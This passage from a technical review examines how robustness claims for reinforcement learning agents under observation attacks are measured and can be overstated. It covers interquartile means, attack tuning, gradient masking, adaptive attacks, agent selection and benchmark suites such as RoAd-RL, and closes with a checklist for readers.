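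Andam and colleagues trained their own agents, so the gap cannot be due to the attackers alone. The new agent's nominal return was 6,129, compared with 4,912 for the old one, so the two probably walk differently. The new agent was trained with a convex-relaxation penalty, and the 2020 agent trained that way kept a return of 2,076, rather than 2,468. The software also differs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a companion study with identical figures for the SA penalty, uses a newer version of the simulated tasks. It also reports an error in the older code for the noisy gradient steps used to train the 2,468 agent.

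The two papers also average differently. The 2020 figures are ordinary means, while the 2026 figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. If a robot falls early in three quarters of its episodes, for a return of 300, and walks the whole way in the rest, for a return of 5,000, its ordinary mean is 1,475 but its interquartile mean is 300. The interquartile mean of 401 is reported with a standard deviation of 2,097, which suggests a similar mixture, so the ordinary mean may be much higher. The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If the robot fell in only a fifth of its episodes, its interquartile mean would be 5,000.

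Other results show that a larger sweep does not always lower the return. The table compares the 2021 paper on ATLA, which trains an agent and an attacker in turn, with the 2026 sweep. Each cell gives the nominal return and the lowest return under attack.

| Training | Task | 2021 paper | 2026 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | Hopper | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,555 / 1,129 |
| SA penalty | HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
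| SA penalty | Walker2d | 4,487 / 2,908 | 6,129 / 401 |
| ATLA | Hopper | 2,559 / 976 | 3,261 / 869 |
| ATLA | HalfCheetah | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,401 / 343 |
| ATLA | Walker2d | 3,138 / 2,213 | 6,132 / 222 |

The two sets of results are close for the SA penalty in Hopper, and in HalfCheetah the new SA agent had a higher return under attack than the old one. Differences between the agents must therefore matter too. Running the new sweep on the 2020 agents would separate the two causes. Those agents are public, but according to the companion study, old saved agents load only in the old code and simulator.

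### Tuning the attack to the victim

Attack settings that work well against one agent may fail against another. In the companion study, Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents and attacked each with PA-AD in 432 settings. They found little overlap between agents in the strongest 5% of settings. A tester who tunes an attack on an undefended agent and reuses the settings on a defended one may therefore mistake the effect of poor tuning for robustness.

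The strongest attackers can also be rare. The companion study reports the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers, a measure called conditional value at risk. In Walker2d, it compares the SA agent with one trained by Advis, a new method that estimates the return under attack from episodes recorded without an attack. The Advis agent had a higher average return over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but the SA agent did better over larger shares, so its very low returns came from a small minority of attackers.

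If 2% of attackers find a serious weakness, a test with 30 randomly chosen attackers has a 55% chance of including none of them. With 216 attackers, the chance is about 1%.

A tester who can't run a full sweep can try attack settings at random and record the lowest return. In a small experiment with Robust Sarsa, Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. With more settings, the strongest attack they found came closer to the strongest from the full grid, but never beat it. If the lowest return is still falling when the tester stops, the true worst case is probably lower.

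### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a study of classifiers, warns that a defence may rely on masking even when its designers try to avoid it. The study treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

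Suppose a DQN agent gives its two actions values of 5 and 4. The usual attack converts these values into probabilities with the softmax function and changes the observation to lower the first action's probability, which starts at 0.73. Multiplying every output of the network by 1,000 doesn't change the agent's choice for any observation, so the agent is exactly as vulnerable as before. But with values of 5,000 and 4,000, the first probability rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0, so FGSM and PGD leave the observation unchanged. An attacker who uses the difference between the two values instead of the softmax probability gets a useful gradient again.

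Several results should make a reader suspect masking:

- One gradient step does more harm than many.
- Changes computed on another model do more harm than changes computed on the victim.
- The attack stays harmless even when the budget is large enough to replace the observation completely.

These signs are less conclusive for agents than for classifiers. An attack that pushes a policy off its preferred action isn't optimized to lower the return, so extra steps can change the action more while reducing the return less.

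In their *ARB4WM* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks on one Dreamer-type agent also work on others. On one task, changes computed on the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent left three other agents with about a quarter of the maximum score, averaged over several budgets. The chart omits the scores of agents attacked by the same method through their own gradients, so readers cannot use it to check for masking.

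### Attackers that ignore the defence

An attack on a system that filters its observations has to account for the filter, but some filters have no useful gradient. Rounding a reading to one of 16 levels, for example, gives the same output for any change that stays within a level. In that case, the attacker can run the real filter but compute the gradient as if the filter passed its input through unchanged. If the filter adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

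Zhang and colleagues use approximations of this kind and measure how much of the lost return a defence recovers:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

Suppose an agent scores 900 without an attack, 300 under attack, and 600 under the same attack with a filter. The filter recovers half of the lost score. If an attacker who accounts for the filter lowers the score to 360, the filter recovers only 10%. The researchers call the difference between the two recovery rates, here 40 percentage points, the adaptive gap.

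On eight tasks, image compression and median filtering recovered the most score against attackers who ignored them, but they also had large adaptive gaps. Adding random noise had a smaller gap only because it recovered little in the first place, and it sometimes lowered the score. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a defence is good.

An adaptive attack can be badly designed. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests an attacker who tries to mislead the policy while keeping a detector's anomaly score low. Some of the agent's rewards were higher under this attack than under one that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the attack that ignores it, so the best adaptive attack does at least as much harm. Where the reward was higher under the adaptive attack, the other attack gives the better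 estimate of the worst case.

### Lucky runs and selected agents

Agents trained the same way from different random starts can differ greatly in robustness. If a quarter of training runs produce a fragile agent, there is a 42% chance that three runs will produce none, and about a 1% chance that 15 runs will produce none. Andam and colleagues trained from three random starts and do not explain how these enter their main table. The 2021 ATLA paper reported the median of 21 agents, which is closer to what someone who trains a single agent can expect.

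Andam and colleagues also chose which agents to report partly by their results under attack. They first picked agents with good nominal returns and discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They then ran the full sweep on the rest and reported the agent that did best.

Choosing the agent with the best result from a sweep of attacks tends to favour agents whose attackers happened to do badly. Suppose five agents are equally robust, and the lowest return in a sweep averages 2,000 for each, with a standard deviation of 500 due to chance. The highest of the five results will average about 2,580, but a new sweep against that agent would probably give a result near 2,000.

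Selection can also distort comparisons between methods. For each choice of learning rates, the appendix lists 8 settings for the SA penalty but at least 16 for its constrained version, which also had three possible limits on the lost return. So the constrained version had more chances to produce a lucky result. But selection doesn't explain the SA penalty's 401 in Walker2d, because this score was the best among the SA agents in the full sweep.

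A tester can reasonably choose a robust agent by attacking several candidates, but should then train new attackers against the chosen agent and report those results. The new attackers should preferably include a kind not used in the selection. Newly trained attackers have exposed weaknesses in Go programs that had withstood all earlier attackers.

### What test suites standardise

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library that gives policies, attacks, defences and measures a common format. The library fixes the random seeds, runs every combination over several budgets, and saves the results in the same form. The researchers tested six agents with three attacks and seven defences, plus runs without an attack or a defence, totalling 115,200 episodes.

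The main score is the average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. The table gives some of the results for a lunar landing task and a motorway driving task. SAC is another common training algorithm, used here for continuous actions.

| Agent and task | FGSM | PGD | PGD, observations averaged | PGD, outliers clipped |
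|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, landing | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.871 | −0.467 |
| SAC, landing | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.846 |
| PPO, driving | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SAC, driving | 1.002 | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.302 |

FGSM did more harm than PGD to the DQN agent, which is one of the warning signs above. The cause may be the library's default PGD settings, which use ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. If one step moves a reading the wrong way, PGD changes that reading by at most 80% of the budget in total, while FGSM always uses the full budget.

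The PPO driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. It may choose the same action whatever it observes, and if so, the test shows little about attacks. Masked gradients would not explain the identical scores, because the defences alter observations without using gradients.

The SAC driving agent also looks robust, but the attacks on it were limited to smaller perturbations. The library measures perturbations with the max norm for agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for those with continuous actions. With 25 readings, a max-norm limit of 0.05 allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.25, five times the SAC agent's limit. Averaging recent observations nearly halved the SAC agent's score, although Mohan and colleagues describe that defence as consistently strong.

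Users of RoAd-RL have to do the hardest parts of a test themselves. It includes no trained attackers, and its attacks receive the policy but not the defence. One defence averages the last three observations, so if an attacker made the same change to all three, the average would shift by the full change. Users can account for this by including the defence in the policy that the attack receives. They also have to train several agents, because the three seeds in the study vary the episodes but not the training.

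Other suites fill some of these gaps. The companion study by Andam and colleagues comes with advrl, a library that includes Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, and *ARB4WM* adds attacks that account for input filters. For segmentation, the SEA ensemble can serve as a common test because it runs the same three attacks on every model. *RockNER* provides a shared set of altered sentences for testing taggers, but the sentences are fixed, so they can't be adapted to a new tagger's weaknesses. Mohan and colleagues' comparison of test libraries covers only tools for classifiers and agents.

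### Reading a claimed result

1. **Budget.** Find the size limit, the norm, the scale of the inputs and the number of steps or words the attacker may change. Check that every model in the comparison faced the same limits.
2. **Strongest attack.** Use the lowest attacked score, not the average over attacks. For an agent, look for an attacker trained over whole episodes. For a tagger or parser, check that people confirmed the correct output of the altered sentences. If the system has a separate filter or detector, the attack must account for it.
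3. **Tuning.** Look for the number of settings tried against this particular model, and whether the score was still falling when the search ended.
4. **Spread over seeds.** Find out how many models the researchers trained and whether the figure describes the median or the best. If they chose the model by its score under attack, look for a second test with new attackers.
5. **Nominal score.** Compare the scores themselves, not just the share lost. In HalfCheetah, RADIAL's return fell by less than 1% under attack, from 4,054 to 4,028. The constrained SA agent lost almost 4% but still earned 4,802.
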